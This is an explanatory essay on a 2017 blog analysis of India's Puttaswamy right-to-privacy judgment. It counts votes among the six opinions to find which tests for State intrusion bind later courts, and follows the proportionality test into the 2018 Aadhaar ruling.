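# The 2017 analysis of India's Puttaswamy privacy judgment by Bhandari, Kak, Parsheera and Rahman

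## The case and the six opinions, as the four authors read them

On 24 August 2017, nine judges of the Supreme Court of India unanimously held in Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India that the Indian Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. But they wrote six separate opinions, totalling 547 pages, and differed on when the State may override the right. Lower courts and smaller benches of the Supreme Court have to follow the judgment, so they need to work out which parts of the opinions are binding.

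Bhandari, Kak and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of Puttaswamy*, made an early attempt to do that. Their article appeared on the Leap Blog, an Indian policy blog, on 20 September 2017, less than four weeks after the ruling. Vrinda Bhandari was then a practising advocate in Delhi, and Amba Kak was a technology policy fellow at Mozilla. Smriti Parsheera and Faiza Rahman were researchers at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy. The journal IndraStra Global reprinted the piece that November. The Social Science Open Access Repository lists the reprint as a five-page peer-reviewed article, though the abstract is the introduction to the blog version and still calls the text a "post". The article is a quick, practical reading of a very long judgment and focuses mainly on what a court should do with the judgment next.

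### Why nine judges sat

The case began as a challenge to Aadhaar, India's identity system, which links a number to a resident's biometric and demographic data. The petitioners argued, among other things, that collecting this data violated their right to privacy. On 11 August 2015 the Attorney General replied that the Constitution did not guarantee a fundamental right to privacy. Bhatia (2017), in *The Supreme Court's Right to Privacy Judgment*, dates the whole constitutional dispute from that reply.

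The Attorney General argued that the Indian Supreme Court decisions recognising a constitutional right to privacy had not laid down valid law, because they departed from the rulings of larger benches. A smaller bench of the Court cannot do this. Eight judges in M.P. Sharma (1954) and six in Kharak Singh (1962) had declined to recognise the right. Many later decisions had recognised it, including People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL) v. Union of India, a 1997 ruling on telephone tapping, but smaller benches had decided all of them.

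Justices Chelameswar, Bobde and Nagappan were then hearing the Aadhaar challenge. According to *Fundamental Right to Privacy*, a case page on the Supreme Court Observer, which tracks the Court's work, they ordered that a bench "of appropriate strength" examine whether the two old decisions were correct. The matter first went to a five-judge bench under Chief Justice Khehar. That bench could not review a ruling by eight judges, so the matter went to a nine-judge bench on 18 July 2017. Chelameswar and Bobde sat on both the three-judge and nine-judge benches.

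The nine judges had to decide only whether a right to privacy existed. They left the Aadhaar challenge to a later bench, which upheld most of the Aadhaar Act in 2018.

### Which parts of the judgment bind later courts

Justice Chandrachud wrote for himself, Chief Justice Khehar, Justice Agrawal and Justice Nazeer. That makes his a plurality opinion: it has more judges behind it than any other, but fewer than half of the bench. Justices Chelameswar, Bobde, Nariman, Sapre and Kaul each wrote alone. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that none of the six opinions binds later courts as a whole. What does bind them is the order of the court, which all nine judges signed. In it the judges did four things:

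1. They overruled M.P. Sharma, which had held that the Constitution does not protect privacy.
2. They overruled Kharak Singh to the extent that it had held the same.
3. They held that Article 21 protects privacy, as something intrinsic to life and personal liberty, and that privacy also belongs to the freedoms in Part III, the part of the Constitution that lists the fundamental rights. (Article 21 guarantees that no one loses life or personal liberty except by a procedure established by law.)
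4. They confirmed that the decisions after Kharak Singh which recognised a right to privacy had stated the law correctly.

P. Puneeth, in *The privacy judgement(s)*, a study of the six opinions in the Indian journal Seminar, points out that only the third item in the court's order is a substantive proposition. The others classify earlier cases as right or wrong. The order omits that the right to privacy has limits, although the judges acknowledge this in every opinion. Puneeth guesses that they thought the point too obvious to state.

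Bhandari and colleagues first describe the order as the only binding part of the judgment, but then say that any proposition on which at least five of the nine judges agree is also binding, even if it doesn't appear in the order. They work with the second statement. Chandrachud's opinion carries four votes, so his view on a point becomes law if one judge outside the plurality shares it, while the other five judges would have to be unanimous to make law without the plurality.

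The authors give one example, that privacy is an inalienable natural right. Puneeth counts votes in the same way and cites paragraphs of the judgment, which show how much the second route adds.

| Proposition | Judges behind it, on Puneeth's references | In the signed order? |
|---|---|---|
| Part III protects privacy | All nine | Yes |
| The right is not absolute | All nine | No |
| The right is inherent and inalienable | Eight (all but Bobde) | No |
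| ADM Jabalpur (1976) was wrong and no longer stands | Six (the plurality, Nariman, Kaul) | No |
| The framers' original intent does not fix the Constitution's meaning | Six (the plurality, Nariman, Kaul) | No |
| Privacy attaches to persons, not places | Five (the plurality, Bobde) | No |
| The State must also protect privacy against private parties | Five (the plurality, Kaul) | No |
| A right does not lapse because few people claim it | Five (the plurality, Kaul) | No |

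ADM Jabalpur shows the difference most clearly. The Court held in that case that people detained during the Emergency of the 1970s could not go to court to enforce their personal liberty. Lawyers had long assumed that later cases had overruled it by implication. Six judges expressly overruled it in 2017, but the order does not mention this. The findings in the last three rows are less secure, because each has exactly five votes and so depends on reading one concurring judge's opinion correctly.

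Counting votes alone cannot prove that a test is binding, though. Bhandari and colleagues recall the settled principle that a case is authority only for what it decides, not for observations made along the way. The nine judges had no particular intrusion to uphold or strike down, so a government lawyer could argue that whatever they wrote about the tests for intrusions was such an observation, however many of them agreed. Bhandari and colleagues do not answer this objection. It probably matters more in theory than in practice, since a bench of two or three judges would hesitate to disregard five members of a bench of nine.

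Puneeth also questions how to count Justice Sapre, who wrote that he had read the opinions of Chelameswar, Bobde, Nariman and Chandrachud and had "nothing more useful to add" to their reasoning and conclusions beyond a few words of concurrence. Taken literally, this means he joined Chandrachud on everything. That would give the plurality opinion five votes, making it a majority opinion and binding in full. The 2017 analysis lists Sapre as a separate concurring judge and does not discuss this possibility.

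Puneeth rejects it for a good reason. Sapre said the same thing about all four opinions, and the four conflict. Nariman and Chandrachud disagree on whether Article 21 incorporates substantive due process, the idea that courts may judge the content of a law as well as the procedure it sets up. Chelameswar and Chandrachud disagree on the test for restricting privacy. Since nobody can agree with both sides, Puneeth counts Sapre as agreeing with the four opinions wherever they do not contradict one another.

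This seems the fairest reading of what Sapre wrote, and it changes the count on some points. Where Chandrachud made a point that the other three opinions did not contradict, Sapre adds a fifth vote that Bhandari and colleagues would have missed. He adds none on the test for intrusions, because the four opinions diverge there. Chandrachud's test, the question that most interests the authors, therefore needs a fifth vote from another judge on either reading.

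In March 2019 two judges, including Sapre, decided Kaikhosru (Chick) Kavasji Framji v. Union of India, a ruling that would make this counting unnecessary. Puneeth reports that they relied on an 1889 English case to hold that when judges deliver several judgments, a proposition in a minority judgment counts as majority law if no other judge dissents from it or contradicts it. Applied to the 2017 judgment, that rule would make nearly every statement in the six opinions binding, except where two of them conflict.

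Puneeth doubts that Kaikhosru is right, and points to Article 145(5) of the Constitution, under which the Court may deliver a judgment only if a majority of the judges who heard the case concur. Another reason for doubt is that none of the nine judges claimed to have read all the other opinions. Chelameswar and Kaul each mentioned reading only Nariman's and Chandrachud's. Nariman and Chandrachud mentioned nobody's, and no other judge mentioned Kaul's. It is hard to treat a judge's silence about an opinion as agreement when that judge may never have seen it. Two judges also cannot bind a larger bench, which is the same principle that sent the privacy question to nine judges. The five-vote rule in the 2017 analysis remains the safer guide because it requires actual agreement.

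### What each judge took privacy to be

Chandrachud treated privacy as an element of human dignity that runs through the other freedoms in Part III and does not exist apart from them. He wrote at length about informational privacy, meaning a person's control over information about themselves, and its link with dignity and autonomy. He discussed data mining and the digital economy, said that India needed a data protection law, and rejected the argument that privacy is a concern only of the elite. He also said the right places a negative duty on the State not to intrude unfairly on a person's privacy and a positive duty to pass laws that stop others from intruding.

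Chelameswar divided the right into repose, sanctuary and intimate decision. Repose is freedom from unwarranted stimuli, sanctuary is protection from intrusive observation, and intimate decision is the freedom to make personal choices about one's own life. A loudspeaker outside the bedroom window would disturb repose, for example, and a hidden camera inside it would breach sanctuary. Nariman endorsed the same scheme, which comes from the American lawyer Gary Bostwick, and then added a classification of his own:

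- invasions of a person's physical body by the State
- unauthorised uses of personal information
- interference with a person's autonomy over fundamental personal choices

The two lists partly overlap. Bostwick lists what a person enjoys when left alone, while Nariman lists what others might do to take it away. Nariman's list is easier to apply to a database because one of its categories covers the misuse of information that was not obtained by watching anyone.

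Bobde approached privacy through the general purpose of fundamental rights, which restrict what legislatures may do and also provide the conditions in which people can develop and live with dignity. Bhandari and colleagues see the same negative and positive sides in Chandrachud's opinion. The difference they see is that Bobde was clear that a claim based on a fundamental right must be brought against the State, while a claim against a private company has to rest on some other law.

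Kaul gave private parties much more attention. He feared surveillance and profiling by the State, and the constant generation, collection and use of data by companies. He was also concerned that big data changes how people behave, since people who know others are recording them may speak less freely. He wanted certain information protected from both the State and private parties. His view of the mechanism was closer to Bobde's than this suggests, since he accepted, in a passage that Puneeth quotes, that enforcing privacy against non-State actors "may require legislative intervention by the State".

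Sapre wrote least about privacy as such. He concentrated on the Preamble to the Constitution and its principles of liberty, dignity and fraternity.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The opinions of Chandrachud, Nariman and Kaul, which together represent six judges, all stress informational privacy, and no judge denied that it forms part of the right. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the judges proposed such different tests for intrusions because they conceived of privacy differently. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Chelameswar and Nariman shared Bostwick's scheme almost word for word, but Chelameswar proposed a special, stricter test for some privacy claims and Nariman, in the authors' account, did not. The judges' differing willingness to rely on the existing case law under each article probably mattered at least as much.

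### The limits proposed by Chelameswar, Nariman, Bobde and Sapre

Of the six judges who wrote opinions, only Chandrachud and Kaul put forward versions of proportionality, a test of whether a restriction on a right has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve that aim, is necessary for it and is not excessive in its effect.

Chelameswar started from the observation that every right in Part III already comes with some requirement of reasonableness, though the requirement differs from one right to the next. He offered a "menu" of four tests, and the choice among them depends on what the intrusion affects:

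| What is at stake | What the State has to show |
|---|---|
| Equality (Article 14), where State action is arbitrary | That the action is reasonable |
| A freedom listed in Article 19, such as speech or movement | That the restriction falls within the grounds which Article 19 itself lists for that freedom |
| Life or personal liberty (Article 21) | That the procedure is just, fair and reasonable |
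| A privacy claim that deserves the highest scrutiny | That the procedure is just, fair and reasonable, and that a compelling state interest justifies the intrusion |

Indian courts already applied the "just, fair and reasonable" standard to any procedure that restricts an Article 21 right. "Compelling state interest" comes from US law, where courts use it mainly in discrimination cases, and it requires an especially weighty government purpose. Chelameswar reserved it for claims that deserve the strictest scrutiny and left everything else under Article 21 to the ordinary standard. But he never said which claims those are or what would trigger the stricter test, and Bhandari and colleagues note that he left both questions to future courts. This is a serious gap, because his opinion gives judges no basis for deciding when a petitioner asks for the stricter test and the government objects.

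Nariman and Bobde adopted the right-by-right idea without the fourth test, at least as the 2017 analysis presents them. For Nariman, an intrusion that affects both personal liberty and equality is tested for arbitrariness and unreasonableness, and one that affects both personal liberty and speech must fall within the permitted restrictions on speech. Bobde likewise held that an intrusion must pass the test for each freedom it touches "in addition to the one applicable to Article 21". Nariman told courts to keep using their existing tests, and Bhandari and colleagues remark that he did not really set out a test of his own.

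Their example of telephone tapping shows how these layers work together. Suppose the government makes over-broad rules that let officials listen to calls. A telephone call is speech, so the rules affect Article 19(1)(a). Listening in also intrudes on the caller's personal liberty, so they affect Article 21. The government then has two separate things to prove:

1. Under Article 19(2), that the rules serve one of the purposes for which the Constitution allows restrictions on speech, such as public order or the security of the State.
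2. Under Article 21, that the procedure for ordering and carrying out a tap is just, fair and reasonable.

Rules must pass both steps. Rules that allowed phone tapping only to protect public order would pass the first step, but they could still fail the second if any junior official could order a tap with no record and no review. A scrupulous procedure for tapping the phones of people who might owe tax might well be fair, but it would fail the first step because protecting revenue is not among the purposes in Article 19(2). Chandrachud's own list of legitimate aims does include protecting revenue, so the right-by-right approach can be stricter than a general test of legitimate aims, at least where speech is involved. The approach also has firm support in precedent. The authors cite the 1997 PUCL decision for this double requirement, and all nine judges confirmed PUCL, along with other post-Kharak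 Singh privacy cases, in the signed order.

The 2017 analysis seems incomplete on Bobde. It mentions compelling state interest only in connection with Chelameswar, while Puneeth finds that Bobde also endorsed the doctrine, at paragraph 419 of the judgment. That would give it two votes, still far short of the five needed for a majority. Puneeth also suggests that the remaining judges meant the same thing when they wrote of "legitimate state interests" or a "legitimate aim". This is a stretch, because in the US cases that "compelling state interest" comes from, "legitimate" refers to the lowest standard and "compelling" to the highest, and Chelameswar used the stronger word to mark off a special class of claims. Bhandari and colleagues had better reason to keep the two terms apart.

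They are most critical of Sapre, who wrote that the State, if it acts lawfully, may restrict privacy on grounds of "social, moral and compelling public interest". They think he borrowed loosely from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and lists the grounds for interfering with it. If he meant this as a new test, they see no clear basis for it in the text of the Indian Constitution. Many fundamental rights, including freedom of speech, do not allow restrictions in the public interest at large. He also did not explain how a court should decide which social or moral interests qualify, or how his "compelling public interest" relates to Chelameswar's compelling state interest.

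The first of these criticisms is strong for speech but weaker for other freedoms. Article 19 permits reasonable restrictions on movement and trade in the interests of the general public, so Sapre's phrase has some basis in the text for those freedoms. If it were applied to speech, a government could defend an intrusion on moral or social grounds broader than any in Article 19(2). The authors avoid that result by reading Sapre charitably, as loosely describing the reasonable restrictions that Article 19 already allows, which vary with the freedom. Puneeth's view that Sapre laid down no test also supports this reading.

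Only Chelameswar, Nariman and Bobde adopt the right-by-right approach, too few to make it binding, but one element of it has the support of seven judges. All three required an intrusion on personal liberty to meet the Article 21 standard, and Chandrachud, writing for four judges, also insisted at paragraph 313 on a procedure that is "fair, just and reasonable". Because all nine judges placed privacy within Article 21 in the signed order, the standard applies to every intrusion by the State on privacy, whatever other freedom the intrusion affects.

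## Did a majority adopt proportionality?

Chandrachud, writing for four judges, and Kaul, writing for himself, both used the word "proportionality" for the test that an intrusion on privacy must pass. That makes five of the nine judges, enough to bind later courts. But Chandrachud and Kaul worded their tests differently, and it is not obvious that all five judges agreed on a test as demanding as the proportionality test European courts apply.

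### What Chandrachud and Kaul required

Chandrachud listed three requirements. "Legality", which he took from the words of Article 21, means that a law must authorise the intrusion. "Need", which he linked to Article 14's protection against arbitrary State action, means that the law must pursue a legitimate state aim. Puneeth quotes examples of such aims from Chandrachud's opinion, including protecting national security, preventing and investigating crime, and stopping the waste of welfare benefits.

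The last requirement is proportionality, which Chandrachud described in two ways, both quoted in Mariyam Kamil's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Right to Privacy in India* (2022). In the body of his opinion he wrote that the means must be "proportional to the object and needs" of the law, and that the "nature and quality of the encroachment" must not be disproportionate to the law's purpose. In his conclusions he wrote only that proportionality "ensures a rational nexus" between the law's objects and the means of achieving them. A rational nexus is a reasonable connection, and requiring one is the least demanding part of a full proportionality test.

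Kaul's four-part test is at paragraph 71 of his opinion in the Supreme Court of India's text, under the heading "Principle of Proportionality and Legitimacy". He put the four parts in quotation marks and called them "the test suggested" for limiting the State's discretion, without saying who had suggested it or explaining the parts. He then listed grounds that may justify a restriction, including national security, criminal investigation, research and tax. The list is drawn from the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation, and all the grounds are "subject to the principle of proportionality".

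Bhandari and colleagues combine the two tests into one with four elements:

| Element | Chandrachud (four judges) | Kaul (one judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | A law must exist | The action must be "sanctioned by law" |
| Legitimate goal | The law must pursue a legitimate state aim | The action must be "necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim" |
| Proportionality | There must be a rational nexus between objects and means | The extent of the interference must be "proportionate to the need" for it |
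| Procedural guarantees | Not listed separately | There must be guarantees against abuse |

They offer this as "one way of reading the judgment". But they regard it as certain that an intrusion must at least follow a just, fair and reasonable procedure under Article 21, however later courts treat proportionality.

### How far the five votes go

The authors write that Chandrachud's and Kaul's opinions, "representing the views of five judges", say more than the others about how to apply Article 21. In their introduction, they conclude from this that a majority agreed to apply "the European standard of proportionality" to future intrusions.

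Their discussion of the opinions does not support that. They write that Chandrachud "stops short" of the technical European standard, with its focus on narrow tailoring and the least restrictive means. This means he did not require necessity, the rule that a measure is allowed only if no equally effective one would restrict the right less. They list necessity, which they equate with narrow tailoring, among the requirements of Kaul's test, but add that his additional observations are not part of the majority view. On their account, Kaul was therefore the only judge to require necessity.

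The authors do qualify the introduction by saying they expect the "rigour and technicality" of the test to vary with the interests at stake and to develop case by case. This would reconcile the two statements if the judges had all adopted the same test and left only its strictness open. But a test without a necessity requirement lacks a step, so even a court that applies the other steps very strictly never asks whether a milder measure would have worked.

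A narrower claim is defensible. Five judges agreed that the State needs a law, a legitimate aim and at least a rational nexus between the aim and the means, and they called this proportionality. The just, fair and reasonable standard also applies. The judges' proportionality test should not be called "European", at least if that word is meant to include necessity.

Kamil doubts that even the rational nexus requirement adds much to earlier law, since a measure with no rational connection to its aim would already have failed the reasonableness review Indian courts applied before 2017. If she is right, the narrower claim mostly restates existing law in new terms.

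### A hypothetical: a year of phone locations

A hypothetical shows why necessity matters. Suppose Parliament passes a law under which the police store the location of every resident's phone for a year to catch car thieves. In one city, the law covers ten million phones, and thieves steal 5,000 cars a year.

A law authorises the scheme, and preventing and investigating crime is on Chandrachud's list of legitimate aims. The scheme also has a rational nexus to that aim. If a car is stolen from a street at 2 a.m., the police can look up which phones were there and then moved off at the speed of a car. The records would probably help to catch some thieves, so the scheme passes.

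Under a necessity test, a court would then compare the scheme with the alternatives. The police could ask phone companies which phones were near each theft when it happened. That would mean 5,000 limited requests instead of a year's movements for ten million people. The police might object that owners sometimes report thefts after the companies have deleted their records, but requiring the companies to keep records for two weeks might cover nearly all of those cases. If this alternative worked as well as the police database, the database would fail the test.

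The procedural minimum might not change this result. Suppose a judge has to approve every search of the database, and the police log each search and notify the people concerned afterwards. The procedure looks fair, but the State still holds a record of where everybody has been. A resident could argue that collecting this record is oppressive, which the Article 21 standard also forbids. That argument is less certain than pointing to a milder measure that would catch the same thieves.

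### Bhatia's case for a necessity test

Bhatia, writing a week before the 2017 analysis appeared, concluded that the State must prove necessity. Part of his argument rests on the order that all nine judges signed, so it does not depend on counting opinions. That order confirmed the privacy decisions that followed Kharak Singh. In one of them, Gobind v. State of Madhya Pradesh (1975), the Court had required both a compelling state interest and a narrowly tailored law. In another, PUCL, the telephone-tapping case, the Court upheld tapping only under guidelines that limited it to targeted surveillance.

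Bhatia also relies on State of Maharashtra v. Bharat Shantilal Shah, a later case about intercepting calls in organised crime investigations. Under the statute in that case, an application to intercept had to state whether the police had tried other methods, or why those methods would probably fail or be too dangerous. This requirement is close to a necessity test for each interception. If these cases are good law, all nine judges already support a necessity test.

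This argument is stronger than it first appears, but the older cases can be read another way. Kamil reads both PUCL and Shah as applying ordinary reasonableness review. She finds that before 2017 the courts generally kept the stricter standard for decisional privacy (personal choices about matters such as pregnancy and marriage) and used reasonableness for searches and personal information. Phone locations would fall under reasonableness. Chelameswar also observed, in a passage that Bhatia himself quotes, that courts had most commonly used the just, fair and reasonable standard in privacy cases.

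Shah is the weaker of the two precedents for Bhatia because the legislature had already written the safeguards into the statute. The Court's approval of that statute does not prove that it would strike down one without them. PUCL is stronger because the Court imposed the limits itself.

Bhatia also relies on the wording of the 2017 tests. Chandrachud chose the word "proportionality", which has an established meaning in Europe, Canada and South Africa. Bhatia quotes a Canadian formulation with three parts: a rational connection to the objective, as little impairment of the right as possible, and effects that do not outweigh the objective. A rational nexus is only the first part, so Bhatia thinks Chandrachud did not exclude the other two by mentioning it.

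Bhatia adds that the Supreme Court had already spelled out several aspects of proportionality in other cases. Kamil's thesis gives the example of Binoy Viswam v. Union of India, a June 2017 ruling in which the Court described a test that included the absence of less restrictive alternatives. A judge who used the term "proportionality" in Puttaswamy two months later could reasonably expect lawyers to know what it covered.

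Bhatia thinks Kaul's opinion removes any remaining doubt. He says it is settled law that when a separate opinion turns a plurality into a majority on some point, it becomes the "controlling opinion" on that point. Kaul expressly required that an intrusion be necessary and proportionate, so Bhatia concludes that Kaul's four-part test is the law.

Bhatia then argues that once a petitioner shows an infringement of privacy, the State bears the burden of proving, with real evidence, that the measure is necessary and proportionate. He would let courts defer somewhat to the State on whether an aim is legitimate, but not on the means.

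Who bears the burden of proof could decide the outcome of the phone-location case. The police know how many thefts owners report late and how often old records have solved a case, while a resident who had to prove that two weeks of records would be enough might be unable to get those figures. But neither Chandrachud nor Kaul mentions the burden of proof in his list of requirements. Bhatia infers it from his understanding of proportionality, so the inference holds only if that understanding is correct.

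### Are the two tests the same?

Puneeth reaches a similar result more simply. He holds that the two judges formulated their tests differently but gave them identical content, so the test has majority support and there is no need for a controlling opinion. He prefers Kaul's version only because its four separate parts are easier for a court to apply.

Puneeth's best argument is that Chandrachud implicitly required safeguards against abuse. Chandrachud did not list procedural guarantees among his three requirements, but he insisted elsewhere that the State may curtail privacy only under a law with a fair, just and reasonable procedure. Puneeth considers safeguards an obvious part of such a procedure. This is persuasive, since a procedure without them would hardly be fair.

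Bhandari and colleagues come close to admitting this when they say that Kaul's fourth element echoes the requirement in Article 21 of a "procedure established by law". They were therefore too cautious to attribute procedural guarantees to Kaul alone. At least five judges required fair procedure, though not necessarily any particular safeguard, such as approval by a judge.

Puneeth's claim is harder to accept for necessity, which he does not argue for separately. Its best textual support is that Chandrachud called his second requirement "need" and Kaul used the word "necessary". But Chandrachud defined need by the existence of a legitimate aim, so the phone-location scheme meets his requirement because the State needs to deal with car theft. Kaul required the *action* to be necessary, so the State would have to justify storing the locations. The State could easily prove one of these and fail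 to prove the other.

### Kamil's count and Justice Bobde

Kamil finds that the 2017 judgment gave no clear answer. She sorts the nine judges as follows:

| Opinion | Votes | Standard, according to Kamil |
|---|---|---|
| Chelameswar, Bobde and Sapre | 3 | Compelling state interest |
| Kaul | 1 | Proportionality |
| Chandrachud | 4 | Unclear |
| Nariman | 1 | Unclear |

Nariman wrote that an intrusion must meet "the balancing test" that applies to the right it infringes. Kamil thinks he may have meant proportionality, or may only have meant that courts must balance conflicting rights. Even if he meant proportionality, he and Kaul provide only two votes for it. A majority needs the four votes behind Chandrachud's opinion, so the ambiguity in that opinion matters a great deal to Kamil.

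Kamil sees the ambiguity in the body of his opinion as well as in the conclusions. His remark about the "nature and quality of the encroachment" sounds like balancing, the stage at which a court weighs the harm to the right against the public benefit. But in the previous sentence he compared the law's means with its object, as courts already did when they reviewed a law for reasonableness, and he may have intended no more than that. Kamil is less sceptical elsewhere in the thesis, where she writes that the majority view "arguably" supports proportionality. In her account, the Court gave a clear answer only in 2018, when it adopted a four-stage test.

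Her count of three judges for compelling state interest conflicts with Bhatia's reading of Bobde. Bhatia thinks Bobde asked the State to show only that its law was rational, a much weaker standard. Amber Sinha, in *The Fundamental Right to Privacy*, a paper for the Centre for Internet and Society, also says Bobde applied the milder reasonableness test.

Both readings have some basis in Bobde's opinion in *Puttaswamy*. He mentioned a "compelling state interest" at paragraph 38, while answering the Attorney General's argument that a right to privacy would complicate the State's exercise of its powers. He replied that the State could always impose a reasonable restriction to protect such an interest, as it could with any other fundamental right. One paragraph earlier, he had said he would deal with the government's arguments before turning to how courts should review violations.

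Bobde turned to that question at paragraph 45, under the heading "Standards of Review of Privacy Violations". There he identified the standard test under Article 21 as "rationality review" and did not mention a compelling interest, so Bhatia's reading is closer to the text. But Bhatia makes the test sound a little weaker than it is. Bobde described it as a minimum, required the procedure to be fair and not oppressive, and added the tests for any other right that the intrusion affects.

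If Justice Bobde is not counted as supporting the compelling state interest test, at most two judges support it. This does not add a vote for proportionality, because he did not adopt that test on either reading of his opinion.

### Kaul's wording and Chandrachud's "rational nexus"

Two disagreements remain, and the first is whether Kaul's wording controls. Bhatia cites no authority for his rule in the article, and the rule is difficult to reconcile with how a majority forms. If four judges require a law, an aim and a rational nexus, and a fifth requires all of these plus necessity, then all five agree on the law, the aim and the nexus, but only one requires necessity. Bhandari and colleagues were therefore right to leave Kaul's additions out of the majority view.

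Bhatia would reply that Kaul only stated Chandrachud's test more clearly. Kaul had read Chandrachud's opinion and recorded no disagreement with the test. But he expressly agreed with Chandrachud on data protection, sexual orientation and the overruling of ADM Jabalpur, and he did not do so when he set out his four requirements. His wording is weak evidence of what four other judges meant.

The other disagreement, over whether "rational nexus" limits what Chandrachud meant by proportionality, is therefore more important. The phrase is the only definition of proportionality he gave in his conclusions, where a court would normally look for a judge's considered statement of the law. But a rational measure can still intrude too much, so his remark about the "nature and quality of the encroachment" would have little purpose if a rational nexus were enough. In his 2018 dissent, in words that Kamil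 quotes, he also restated the test as allowing intrusion "only to the minimum degree necessary". This supports Bhatia, but it came a year later, and none of the three judges who had joined him in 2017 sat on that bench.

The body of the 2017 opinion probably requires more than a rational nexus. It gives a court grounds to strike down an intrusion that is excessive for its purpose, and with Kaul's vote that view has a majority. But Chandrachud did not mention less restrictive alternatives in either passage. A resident challenging the phone-location law could rely on five judges to argue that a year of records of everyone's movements is excessive for catching car thieves. Only Kaul's opinion and a disputed reading of the older cases would support the argument that the law is invalid because two weeks of records would work just as well.

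## The test applied in the 2018 Aadhaar judgment

Bhandari and colleagues ended their article by predicting that the "real test of privacy" would be how later courts applied the 2017 judgment. They left open, among other questions, whether the efficiency of a database of all citizens outweighs the autonomy of people who resist it. They did not name Aadhaar at that point, but a reader commenting under the post applied their four elements to it and concluded that the government could not make people link Aadhaar numbers to their tax records, bank accounts or SIM cards.

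On 26 September 2018, five Supreme Court judges decided the challenge to the Aadhaar Act of 2016. Only Chandrachud had also sat on the nine-judge bench. Justice Sikri's majority opinion, written for himself, Chief Justice Misra and Justice Khanwilkar, upheld most of the Act. Justice Bhushan reached nearly the same result in a concurring opinion. Chandrachud dissented and held the whole Act unconstitutional.

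### The majority's version of proportionality

Sikri counted votes in the 2017 judgment, much as Bhandari and colleagues had done, to decide how important the State's aim had to be. Chelameswar and Sapre had required a compelling state interest. Chandrachud, writing for four judges, had required only a legitimate one, and Kaul had "virtually adopted the same test". Sikri therefore took legitimate state interest as the majority view.

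His list of requirements for an intrusion on privacy repeats three of Kaul's four almost word for word but leaves out the fourth, guarantees against abuse.

For the content of proportionality he turned to Modern Dental College v. State of Madhya Pradesh, a 2016 decision about restrictions on the right to carry on an occupation. The Court had taken a four-stage test there from Aharon Barak, a former head of Israel's Supreme Court:

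1. **Legitimate goal.** The measure must pursue a legitimate goal.
2. **Suitability.** It must be a suitable means of furthering that goal.
3. **Necessity.** There must be no less restrictive but equally effective alternative.
4. **Balancing.** It must not have a disproportionate impact on the person whose right it restricts.

Sikri wrote that the nine judges had approved these stages in 2017. That is hard to reconcile with their opinions, since only Kaul had clearly required necessity. But the others had not ruled it out, so a smaller bench could add it without contradicting them. Chandrachud, dissenting, also required the State to show that less intrusive measures would not be enough. Four of the five judges in 2018 therefore treated necessity as part of the test, which settled in practice much of what the 2017 opinions had left unclear.

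The majority then complicated the test. Sikri compared the German approach, which the four stages largely follow, with the Canadian one. German courts count an alternative only if it is equally effective. Almost every alternative has some disadvantage, so measures rarely fail at the necessity stage and the outcome usually depends on balancing. Canadian courts ask whether the measure impairs the right "as little as possible", without requiring the alternative to be equally effective. Read literally, the Canadian test could leave a legislature with only one permissible policy.

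Sikri took his compromise from the legal scholar David Bilchitz. Under Bilchitz's approach, a court lists the possible alternatives and asks whether each achieves the aim in a "real and substantial manner". It then compares their effects on the right and decides whether any of them is preferable overall. Sikri adopted this as a refinement of the German test. He also borrowed Canada's requirements that the goal be important enough to override a right and that the measure impair the right as little as possible.

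These elements do not fit together well, because the necessity stage, as Sikri listed it, requires an alternative to be *equally* effective, while Bilchitz's method is meant to avoid that requirement. A judge applying the majority's test would not know whether to reject a much less intrusive alternative that worked slightly less well.

### Taking Aadhaar through the stages

To enrol, a resident gives their name, date of birth, address and gender, and has their photograph, fingerprints and iris scans taken. The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the system, stores this information in a central database. Under section 7 of the Act, the government may demand an Aadhaar number from anyone claiming a subsidy, benefit or service paid for from the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account. When someone makes a claim, the agency handling it sends their number and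 biometric data to the Authority, which confirms whether they match.

**Legality** was easy to satisfy from 2016, when Parliament passed an Act. But the government had launched the scheme in 2009 by executive notification and enrolled people for years without a statute. The majority accepted section 59 of the Act, which validated those years retrospectively. Chandrachud replied that the 2009 notification had never authorised the collection of biometric data, and that Parliament could not pretend safeguards had existed when they had not. His objection is strong, because a law is required to protect people at the time of the intrusion.

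All five judges accepted that ensuring welfare reaches the people entitled to it is a **legitimate goal** for the State. The majority relied on official reports that the Attorney General had cited. Auditors had found 19.3 million bogus ration cards in 13 states, and the Planning Commission had estimated that 16.67% of subsidised food grain leaked through cards for people who did not exist.

At the **suitability** stage, the majority reasoned that Aadhaar would stop such fraud because anyone who tried to enrol twice would match an existing record. This reasoning holds for schemes in which people claim under several names. In ThePrint's *On privacy, Supreme Court's Aadhaar verdict doesn't even engage with the concerns*, Madhav Khosla and Ananth Padmanabhan object that section 7 covers every service paid for from the Consolidated Fund, though only a few of these services had lost money to duplicate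 identities. They would have limited Aadhaar to schemes with demonstrated losses. The majority narrowed section 7 to welfare schemes for a "particular deprived class", but did not require evidence for each scheme.

Sikri dealt with **necessity** in a single paragraph. He concluded from past fraud that no less restrictive measure could achieve the same purpose, and added that the petitioners could not suggest one despite repeated questions. Yet two paragraphs later, he recorded their argument that "various other methods" of identification were available. Prashant Reddy T., a law professor in Hyderabad, pointed out in The Wire that the petitioners had proposed smart cards, and that Sikri himself had recorded the State of Gujarat's argument against the cards.

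Smart cards show why the unresolved choice between the German test and Bilchitz's method matters. Each card would hold its owner's biometric data, so a ration shop could check a customer's fingerprint against the card without contacting a central database. This would stop people from collecting rice on somebody else's card, but without some central comparison at enrolment, one person might obtain two cards under two names. Under the strict German test, that weakness would probably be enough to rule out smart cards. Under Bilchitz's method, the judges would have had to ask whether the cards would still prevent most of the fraud, and whether preventing the rest justified a central biometric database of almost 1.1 billion people.

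The majority had evidence for such a comparison. The Attorney General cited a report by the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, which estimated that ghost workers and manipulated attendance records caused a 12% leakage in the rural employment scheme. The report assumed that paying wages through Aadhaar-enabled bank accounts could recover five percentage points, and that automating the attendance records could recover the other seven. If the government could automate those records without biometrics, more than half of the saving might not have needed Aadhaar. The majority repeated the figures but did not raise this possibility.

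The majority devoted more than thirty paragraphs to balancing. It described the intrusion as minimal because the Authority collected no information about religion, caste, income or medical history, and did not record why a person was proving their identity. It then weighed the right to privacy against the same people's rights to food, shelter and employment, and concluded that enrolment empowered them.

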